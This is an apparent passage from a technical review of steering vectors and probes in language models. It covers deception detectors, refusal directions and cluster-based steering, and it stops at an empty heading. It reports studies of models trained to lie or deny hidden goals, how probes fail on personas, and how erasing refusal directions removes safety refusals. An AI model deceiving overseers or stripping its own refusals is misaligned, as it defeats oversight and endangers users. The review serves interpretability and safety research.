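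Steering worked better with domain-specific directions than with the general one. Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%.

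Ying and colleagues think the choice of test explains much of this. The test questions were factual, as were most of the domains that supplied specific directions, but the general direction also contained variation related to sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that the general direction is a combination that is useful for reading, but that only its specific components affect the output.

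The reported effects are modest and change the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The vectors also came from trained probes, and directions that classify well often steer poorly. An average of the domains' mean differences might have behaved differently, so the experiment doesn't show that pooling δ across domains would harm steering.

The number of directions can depend on training as well as on the concept. Without the ethical statements, truth probes had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.59 between the two versions. Chat training moves sycophantic lies away from the other subtypes.

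### Matching the probe to the deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue for several detectors instead of one. They tested their instruction-based probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma-2-9B-IT. The deceptive replies included deliberate underperformance, disinformation and lies told under pressure.

| Probe | Mean AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
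| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, from those written for types of deception | 0.797 |

Switching to the best single probe gained 0.032, while choosing a different probe for each dataset gained 0.108. The largest gain was on questions about well-known facts, where the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe based on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the generic probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to replies that don't fit the role, which resembles the violated expectations in Ying and colleagues' inverted dataset.

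Natarajan and colleagues chose the matching probes after seeing the results, and the best of several probes looks good partly by luck. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of 0.02 in their AUCs, the highest AUC would on average be 0.035 too high. To check for this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance, so luck can't explain most of the ranking. However, someone deploying a detector may have no labelled examples for choosing a probe.

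Their synthetic test addresses this by fixing the match in advance. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and tested every probe on each dataset. The matched probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8 of 16. Random ranking among the 16 type-specific probes would put it in the top three about three times, so naming the type does help. The test was easy, however, because its prompts asked for the same named behaviours as the training prompts, in different words. Lies that a model tells without being prompted to may not fit any of the 16 descriptions.

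Sixteen directions are also probably too many. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by the correlation of their scores, the 16 types formed only four clusters. One contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie, with an average correlation of 0.85, while counterfeit formed a cluster by itself. Many probes scored high on several of the synthetic datasets, and Natarajan and colleagues concede that the probes may partly detect a shared intent to deceive.

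These probes are logistic regressions on standardised activations, so the comparison doesn't directly test pooled mean differences. It doesn't test pooling across the ten datasets either, because the compared probes were all trained on simple factual statements under an honest or dishonest instruction. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Their lead over the matched probes is much larger than the difference between the matched and generic probes. The poor results may therefore come as much from unrepresentative training data as from any need for separate directions. Training a single probe on examples from all ten datasets would help distinguish these two explanations.

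### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception datasets tell the model to lie, but people worry about the lies it tells without being asked. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged the replies.

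The study computed mean-difference directions from the reply tokens. The cosine similarity between the two settings' directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If the two settings' vectors are equally long, a pooled direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with each fabrication direction and 0.85 with each omission direction. The similarities between settings are only slightly above 0.41, the value below which splitting two equal subtypes is more accurate than pooling them at any sample size. However, noise in the estimates probably makes the settings' directions look less similar than they are.

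Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. Those trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Those trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception. The instructions may explain the difference, since they vary between the classes and give the probe a cue that doesn't exist in the spontaneous setting.

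The difference was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. Trained on instructed examples, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. It apparently classified most of the deception as honest. A probe can thus rank examples well after transfer and still misclassify them with the decision rule it learned.

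Steering mostly showed the opposite asymmetry. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction gave the higher score, 88 against 76. Subtracting the directions reduced deception in both settings.

The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the two settings' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01). So two almost perpendicular directions can both push the model toward deception. A probe could barely detect spontaneous deception at that token. The study covers one model with AI-written scenarios and contains few spontaneous fabrications, so the size of the asymmetry may not generalise.

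### Does "deception" name one concept?

Every experiment here depends on which examples go in the positive class. If deception is one concept with subtypes, a probe that misses some of them needs better training data. If "deception" covers several unrelated processes, they may have nothing in common for a probe to find, and each needs its own label.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue for separating kinds of deception, using a classification adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have been conditioned to do so because whining works. A poker player bluffs strategically, to influence what the opponent believes. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice resembles the dog more than the poker player.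 Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that these behaviours have much in common inside a model, so a detector could catch every strategic lie and miss the conditioned ones, or the reverse.

Role-play also makes deception hard to label, because a model that writes a deceptive character's lines may not be trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had trouble getting Gemini to drop the claim. They think its answers may be honest given the prompt. If so, labelling them as lies would add a group of honest examples to the positive class, and even perfect clustering couldn't show that the group was mislabelled.

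*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) supports this view with experiments on guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the proposed mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, as expected if the model were responding to the chance to mislead. The label "deceptive" can therefore cover both kinds of process.

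The best argument for a single detector comes from narrowing the label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) replace deception with "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They trained single detectors on about 163,000 conversations from 28 families of examples, mostly ones in which the conversation itself reveals the truth. They then tested the detectors on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text alone.

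The detectors generalised widely. When models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, all four types of probe had AUCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. For eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.997 on five, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 on the other three.

More complex probes had an advantage when a hint had led the model to change its answer. The two better probes read many tokens and layers together, and they beat both the linear probe and a small nonlinear network that read only one token. Combining information across the text may have mattered more than drawing a curved boundary, so the advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the lies formed several clusters.

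The format of the data may also explain some of the success. In most of the 28 families, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" comes after the original reply, and many of the tests use similar questions. A false "yes" is the same kind of lie whatever came before it. Hollinsworth and colleagues may have found a way to make different deceptions lead to the same detectable lie. That may be just as useful for a detector, but it doesn't show that the original deceptions share a direction.

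The narrower label still depends on what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that truth and lie probes often fail when a model adopts a persona with false beliefs, and that they also detect concepts that only correlate with lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar case in a model trained to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. Their probe detected the denials almost perfectly when the prompt described a business customer, but caught only 2% when it described a free user, for whom the model didn't promote the company. They suggest that the persona shown to free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, those denials were mislabeled as lies and the probe classified them correctly, but it would have scored the same if it had missed real lies.

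"Knowing falsehood" is the better candidate for a single direction, because its examples have more in common and the evidence of transfer is stronger. This is partly because the category excludes statements that are true but misleading. Someone who wants to detect omission needs separate labels for it, and can pool the two classes later if their directions turn out similar.

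## Refusal: distinct directions with a shared effect

Research on refusal directions began with evidence that a single direction could control refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions as differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then kept the one with the most useful effect on behaviour. By "mediated" they meant that the direction was necessary and sufficient under intervention. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They tested each effect on 100 requests.

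A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. A search that keeps one successful vector doesn't show how many others would have worked, and the experiments treated harmful requests as a single class.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts per class, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was highest between hate speech and help with crimes (0.92) and lowest between incomplete requests and wrongly refused harmless requests (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

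The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil or that lack information. This grouping may partly reflect the source of the prompts. The prompts for all four directions in the second group come from one dataset, CoCoNot. The safety direction from CoCoNot has similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with these four, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for the safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

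The standard contrast also confounds harm with refusal, because it compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. When Joad and colleagues compared refused and answered prompts that were all harmless, the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 with the standard one. The standard direction may therefore reflect the harmfulness of a request more than refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem for "don't know" refusals in a small Qwen model, where the mean difference captured the topics of the questions and a trained probe detected the opening words of a refusal.

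Despite their different angles, the 11 directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. Half of the test prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and each unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which changed almost nothing in Qwen.

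Rates this close to 100% hide differences between the directions. With weaker steering, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of the harmless prompts, while the directions for hate speech and crime made it refuse all of them.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the steered models gave. In Gemma, the direction for requests that presuppose a human body always led to refusals that cited a lack of ability. In 76% of cases, the direction for incomplete requests led to complaints that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Qwen, for example, the human-body direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

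To separate the kind of refusal from the topic, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts so that the topic stayed the same but the expected reason for refusing changed. They then rebuilt the directions and steered Gemma with them. After one rewriting, refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five changed the number of refusals with the intended reason by at most 7, and two lowered it. The kind of refusal can therefore affect the direction independently of the topic, but most of the evidence comes from one rewriting out of six.

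### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned directions called features. A feature fires when its weight in the rebuilt activation is above zero.

For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features were on all 11 lists, and Joad and colleagues call these the core. Other features were specific to a few kinds, such as those linked to legal disclaimers or to short expressions of confusion. On this account, the core determines whether the model refuses, and the specific features determine how it refuses.

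This is the structure d_k = s + e_k from the earlier example, where s is the shared part and e_k is specific to each direction. Adding any d_k adds s, so all the directions can produce refusals even if the e_k point in different directions.

The size of the core is doubtful, however, because the overlap between lists doesn't follow the angles between directions. At the layer where Joad and colleagues computed the similarities, the lists for incomplete requests and wrongly refused ones share 849 features, though the two directions are almost perpendicular. The lists for CoCoNot safety requests and crime share only 789, though their directions have a similarity of 0.89. Few features fire on any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish the classes, and those same features could appear in every list.

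A test with far fewer features supports the account better. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features for each kind and added the result to Gemma's activations. The model then refused 71 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 65 to 100% of the harmless ones. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

### What pooling the kinds adds

If the directions share a part s, averaging over many kinds should isolate it. The mean cosine similarity over all pairs of the 11 directions is 0.55. Suppose the directions have equal length, and the part specific to each direction is perpendicular to s and to the other specific parts. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with s, while their average has a similarity of 0.97, because averaging shrinks the specific parts and leaves s unchanged.

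Joad and colleagues report a result that fits this prediction. They computed mixed directions from prompts of all 11 kinds and measured the share of refusals that disappeared when they erased each direction. The table summarises their results.

| Model | Median of the 11 single kinds | Highest single kind | Mixed direction, average of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 45.8% |
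| Llama-3-8B | 19.5% | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 35.0% |

The mixed direction accounts for far more refusals than a typical single-kind direction in all three models, but it beats the best single-kind direction only in Gemma. The paper's main text gives much higher figures for the mixed direction, from 69.5% to 87.1%, but in the appendix those figures belong to other directions.

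The number of prompts doesn't explain the advantage. The mixed directions used 33 refused prompts and the single-kind directions used 32, and mixed directions based on 55 prompts did slightly worse. The choice of prompts matters much more. In Qwen, the five mixed directions accounted for from 17% to 64% of refusals.

The results for safety directions are a more serious problem for the pooling explanation. According to the text, erasing the safety direction removes most safety refusals, but the safety direction in the table, from WildGuardMix, accounts for only 2 to 14% of all refusals. Joad and colleagues computed another direction from a different selection of WildGuardMix prompts. It accounts for more than 60% of refusals in every model, which fits the claim in the text. This second direction also did better than the average mixed direction in all three models, so a large effect doesn't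 require mixing many kinds of refusal.

The mixed directions also used the same harmless prompts as this more effective safety direction, so their advantage over the single kinds may come partly from the negative class. If the 11 directions have equal length, their average has a similarity of 0.96 with the CoCoNot safety direction, which accounts for only 0.4% of refusals in Gemma. Averaging over kinds alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the mixed direction's 45.8%. Pooling may well cancel the parts specific to each kind, but testing this requires using the same harmless prompts for every direction.

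### Two kinds of refusal with matched prompts

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used much more closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set shared a topic and format. One prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, such as a fact about a fictional person, and another asked for something unsafe. The other two were answerable versions of these. Subtracting each answerable version from its counterpart gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals.

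In six models, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also scaled each direction to length 1 and split it into a common part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths aren't separate evidence, because a cosine similarity of c always gives a common part of length √((1 + c)/2) and a specific part of length √((1 − c)/2).

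The similarities Son and colleagues found are much higher than most of those between safety and inability refusals in Joad and colleagues' data. Better matching may partly explain this, but Son and colleagues also studied different kinds of refusal and chose the layer with the highest agreement.

Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but those trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. Accuracy also depends on the threshold learned in training, so some of the gap may not come from the directions.

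Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The difference between knowledge refusals and safety refusals became pronounced only in the final layers. Adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made a refusal sound more uncertain, and adding the part specific to safety refusals made it refer more to rules and harm. They illustrate this change with a few replies and don't measure how often it happens.

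### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and judged each candidate by its effect on the model's replies. They then looked for concept cones, which are whole sets of directions that affect refusal. An N-dimensional cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

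in which the b_i are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the λ_i are zero or positive, but not all zero. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models.

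Directions in the same cone can have a common effect even when their cosine similarity is low. For example, the vector through the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of only 1/√5, about 0.45, with each basis vector b_i.

Perpendicular directions can still influence one another as the activations pass through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened another that was perpendicular to it. They therefore define two directions as representationally independent if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered.

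They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, though the effect declined with each further direction. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing several together had a larger effect than erasing one. They conclude that refusal depends on several distinct mechanisms, but acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same target replies may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

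### Clusters, effective directions and mechanisms

These studies bear on three claims, none of which implies the next: that a class has several clusters, that several directions affect a behaviour, and that several mechanisms produce it.

Clusters may differ in ways that don't affect the behaviour, as in the earlier example where two clusters of deceptive examples differed only in topic. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* finds that capturing 80% of the variance takes more dimensions for wrongly refused requests than for refused harmful ones. The extra dimensions could likewise have no effect on refusal, since variance includes differences in topic.

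Several effective directions can also belong to one mechanism. Suppose only two of an activation's thousands of coordinates affect refusal, and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests have the values (1, 1) and harmless ones have (0, 0). Adding 2 to either coordinate makes the model refuse a harmless request, and setting either coordinate to zero stops it from refusing a harmful one. Every direction in the quarter-plane between the two axes has the same two effects, so the quarter-plane is a two-dimensional concept cone.

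Erasing one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, so the two axes are also representationally independent, apart from a negligible change in the activation's length. But each class forms a single cluster, and a single sum determines whether the model refuses. If harmful requests varied around (1, 1), erasing both coordinates would prevent more refusals than erasing one. A larger combined effect is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

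Some findings on real models resemble this example. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B and several smaller ones, linked to features such as role-play, that strengthen or weaken it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of selecting neurons that can install refusal in a model. The two selections overlapped by only 3 to 6%, but both installed refusal. This shows redundancy, which could exist within a single mechanism.

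*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general argument. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. For example, if v has length 1 and v₀ is perpendicular to v with length 3, then v + v₀ and v − v₀ have the same effect even though their cosine similarity is −0.8.

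Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In one case, two sentiment vectors with a similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, which could also mean that neither had much effect.

Processes that do different jobs or act at different points are better evidence of distinct mechanisms. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers. The two directions have a similarity of at most 0.10. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS. Detecting harm and writing a refusal thus appear to be separate steps, but they may be successive steps in one process rather than different kinds of refusal.

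Another approach is to test whether an intervention affects one kind of refusal but not another. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals the models were instructed to give, using two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A single direction was enough to control the safety refusals, and several different directions each worked about equally well. Erasing these directions had little effect on the instructed refusals. Even five directions computed from instructed examples didn't reliably control those refusals.

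This doesn't prove that instructed refusals use another mechanism or need more than five dimensions. An instruction might push the same internal score further above its threshold, so that an erasure which stops safety refusals doesn't stop instructed ones. The five directions may also have been poor estimates, since they came from the ends of completed replies, whereas the safety directions came from the ends of prompts. A second intervention that stops instructed refusals and leaves safety refusals intact would be stronger evidence for two mechanisms.

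## Steering with several directions

Optimal transport is the mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible, usually measured by average squared distance. In steering, the aim is to make the distribution of negative activations match that of the positive ones while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing a concept such as toxicity means moving the positive activations to match the negative ones instead.

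### From a shift to an affine map

Every map that turns the negative distribution into the positive one moves the mean by δ. The average squared distance that activations move is at least the squared length of their average movement, which is |δ|². If the classes differ only by a shift, adding δ to every negative activation achieves this minimum, whatever shape the classes have.

For two Gaussian classes with different covariances, the optimal map is affine:

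T(x) = μ1 + A(x − μ0), where A = Σ0^−½ (Σ0^½ Σ1 Σ0^½)^½ Σ0^−½.

The map T subtracts the negative mean μ0 from the activation x, multiplies the result by A to change the covariance from Σ0 to Σ1, and adds the positive mean μ1. When the two covariances have the same principal axes, A scales the distance from the mean along each axis by the ratio of the positive standard deviation to the negative one. When the covariances are equal, A is the identity and T(x) = x + δ.

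A full matrix A has millions of entries for real activations. Linear-AcT needs fewer parameters because it ignores correlations between coordinates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as fitting a separate one-dimensional affine map to each coordinate.

An affine map can match the covariance of a class with subtypes, but it can't create a gap between the subtypes. In the first two-cloud example, the negatives lie around the origin and the positives around (4, 0) and (0, 4). The affine map moves the centre of the negatives to (2, 2) and stretches their cloud by a factor of 3 along the line that joins the positive clusters. A point that starts one standard deviation from the origin in that direction lands at about (4.1, −0.1), close to a cluster. But a point that starts at the origin lands at (2, 2), where the steered cloud is densest and there are almost no positives.

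With more subtypes, adding δ brings an average negative only slightly closer to each one. If four equally common subtypes have orthogonal directions of length 6, δ has length 3. Adding it reduces the average negative's distance from each subtype's centre from 6 to √(36 − 9) ≈ 5.2, and no other multiple of δ would bring it closer.

### Matching clusters with CHaRS

Abdullaev and colleagues built concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering (CHaRS) on the idea that concepts form clusters. The method has four steps.

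1. **Cluster both classes.** K-means splits the negatives into clusters with means a_i and shares p_i, and the positives into clusters with means b_j and shares q_j.
2. **Match the clusters.** A transport plan P specifies how much of the data to send from negative cluster i to positive cluster j. Its rows add up to the p_i and its columns to the q_j. The method chooses the plan that minimises Σ P_ij |b_j − a_i|² + λ Σ P_ij log P_ij. With a small λ, each cluster goes mostly to nearby clusters. With a very large one, it is spread over all the positive clusters in proportion to their shares.
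3. **Average the shifts.** Negative cluster i gets the shift D_i = Σ_j (P_ij / p_i)(b_j − a_i).
4. **Weight the shifts by closeness.** For an activation x, cluster i gets a weight w_i(x) proportional to p_i exp(−|x − a_i|² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1. Steering adds α Σ w_i(x) D_i.

Suppose the negative clusters are at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the positive ones at (0, 3) and (9, 0), all with equal shares. The plan with the smallest total squared distance sends the first negative cluster to (0, 3) and the second to (9, 0), so the shifts are (0, 3) and (3, 0). If λ equals the median squared distance between clusters, as in the released code, 12% of each negative cluster goes to the other target and the shifts become (1.07, 2.64) and (1.93, 0.36). An activation with weights of 0.8 on the first cluster and 0.2 on the second then moves by (1.24, 2.19) at α = 1. Adding δ instead would move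 it by (1.5, 1.5).

Using b_j − a_i as the shift assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances. When Abdullaev and colleagues instead estimated a separate variance for each coordinate in each cluster, steering worked less well, possibly because they had too little data.

CHaRS is closely related to ordinary mean-difference steering. Averaging the shifts over the negative clusters gives

Σ p_i D_i = Σ P_ij (b_j − a_i) = Σ q_j b_j − Σ p_i a_i = μ1 − μ0 = δ.

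The plan drops out because its rows and columns add up to the cluster shares. At α = 1, the movement of an activation is therefore

δ + Σ (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i.

*One Vector or Many?* proves that this equals δ plus a correction that depends on the input. The correction is zero when an activation's weights equal the cluster shares.

The correction also vanishes when the negatives form a single cluster, because step 3 averages over all the positive clusters. So in the example with four orthogonal subtypes, CHaRS with one negative cluster would move the average negative to the same point between the subtypes as δ does. CHaRS can differ from δ only if the negatives also fall into several clusters, or if k-means divides a single cloud of them.

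### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, applying both methods at every layer in turn. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, where lower values mean better predictions, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the result without steering, with Linear-AcT and with CHaRS.

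| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93% / 0.67% / 0.53% | 14.40 / 14.62 / 15.06 | 53.0% / 51.8% / 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80% / 1.93% / 1.23% | 9.17 / 9.32 / 9.85 | 65.5% / 64.6% / 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% / 1.80% / 1.03% | 10.13 / 10.36 / 10.61 | 74.3% / 73.7% / 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT in all three models, and a language model used as a second judge gave the same ranking. On Gemma the difference is about one or two toxic continuations per thousand. Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS doesn't degrade general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but it had higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy in every model. These differences are small, but part of the reduction in toxicity could come from stronger steering.

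For images, they steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, toward a "cyberpunk" or "sketch" style. In paired comparisons, 44 people preferred the style of the CHaRS images to that of the Linear-AcT images 54% of the time for cyberpunk and 79% for sketch. The participants also judged that the CHaRS images matched the caption better in 60% and 63% of comparisons, respectively. The cyberpunk style result is only 1.3 of the reported standard deviations above an even split, so the evidence of a style preference is much stronger for sketch.

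Neither experiment compares CHaRS with adding δ. A refusal test with 104 prompts did, and CHaRS beat adding δ by only one to seven prompts on each model.

*One Vector or Many?* made the missing toxicity comparison between CHaRS and adding δ at every layer, using the released code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, with margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. This is probably because the code computes four clusters from the averages of whole texts but steers individual tokens. With these settings at a single layer, the four cluster means were about equally far from a typical token, and the largest closeness weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average push differed from δ by at most 2.7% of its length.

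This doesn't rule out an advantage on Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues found larger gains. But clustering can explain an improvement over δ only if the correction term is substantial, and it was tiny with these settings.

### Curved paths

Steering can depend on the input without explicit clusters. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) uses polynomial kernel PCA, which describes each activation by a few new coordinates built from products of the old ones. The method computes the mean difference in the new coordinates, moves the activation along it, and converts the result approximately back to activation space. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates don't capture. A straight step in the new coordinates is a curved one in activation space, so its direction and length vary with the starting point.

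In the earlier example of equal opposed subtypes at (6, 0) and (−6, 0), δ is zero. If one of the new coordinates is x₁², the class means differ by 36 in that coordinate. Adding 36 to x₁² would move an activation from x₁ = 1 to about 6.1, and one from x₁ = −1 to about −6.1, so each would end up near the subtype on its own side.

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball steering with adding δ at one fixed layer each in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Curveball steering had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. For example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for δ. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the gain in Phi was 93 points with Curveball steering and 2 with δ.

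The results for open-ended replies were mixed. In Llama, δ did better on three of four traits. It raised rudeness by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for Curveball. In Phi, Curveball did better on two traits, worse on one and equally well on one. In the multiple-choice tests on Phi, δ never raised the target probability by more than 3 points, so the layer may have been a poor choice for it. The comparison doesn't show how either method affected fluency.

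To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues looked for local directions in the corrigibility data at layer 10 of Llama. They ran k-means on the negatives and computed the mean difference between each cluster's members and their paired positives. These local directions formed groups that pointed away from the global δ. The small movements Curveball produced also clustered around several directions.

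This is weak evidence for subtypes, because splitting a single cloud in half also produces different directions, as in the earlier example. Pairing each negative with a positive doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose the concept shifts a single cloud of activations by (2, 0) on average, both classes have a standard deviation of 3 along the second axis, and paired examples' positions on that axis have a correlation of 0.5. If we split the negatives in half by their position on that axis, the halves have means of 2.4 and −2.4 there, but their positive partners average only 1.2 and −1.2. The two local directions are then (2, −1.2) and (2, 1.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

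The directions in which Curveball moves describe what the method does, but steering the model may not require those movements. In fact, corrigibility in Llama was the only multiple-choice comparison in which Curveball did worse than δ, gaining 17 points against 21.

### Conflicting clusters in a vision-language model

*MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains over a global mean difference. They steered LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, on four tasks: the spatial relation of objects, counting, distance and depth. They divided the examples for each task into five clusters by the model's activation just before its answer. They computed each cluster's direction mainly from one representative example, by subtracting the activation for a wrong answer from the activation for a correct one. For a new question, MAST finds the three clusters with the most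 similar activations and adds a weighted average of their directions.

The average cosine similarity between the cluster directions and the global mean was 0.58 for relation, 0.65 for counting, 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth. One relation cluster had a similarity of −0.11. For distance and depth, the directions of the representative examples were almost perpendicular, with average similarities of 0.03 and 0.06. But differences computed from single examples are noisy, so these directions would look nearly perpendicular even if the clusters shared a direction.

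Average accuracy rose from 50.9% without steering to 68.0% with MAST. Steering with the global mean difference gave 49.7%, even after Chen and colleagues tuned its strength on separate questions. Qwen2-VL-7B had a much higher accuracy before steering, 77.4%, which MAST raised to 80.8%. The mean difference had almost no effect on that model.

The baselines were weak in other ways. Chen and colleagues searched for a layer where MAST worked well and didn't repeat the search for δ. In LLaVA, a random direction of matched length scored 52.3%, higher than every baseline built from data. The global mean pools four different tasks, while MAST uses task labels to form its clusters. A separate mean difference for each task would be a natural baseline, but they didn't include one. Their test with a single cluster per task scored only 39.5%, but its directions still came largely from single examples.

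The source of the gain is also unclear. MAST raised accuracy on depth from 73.3% to 99.6%, which seems very high for a method meant to help the model use its existing visual abilities. The directions contrast correct and wrong answers, so they may reflect the form of the answer as well as vision. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answers with instructions to use or ignore the image, steering lowered average accuracy on their validation questions from 47.3% to 22.0%. They caution that other instructions might work better.

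### Tuning and misassigned inputs

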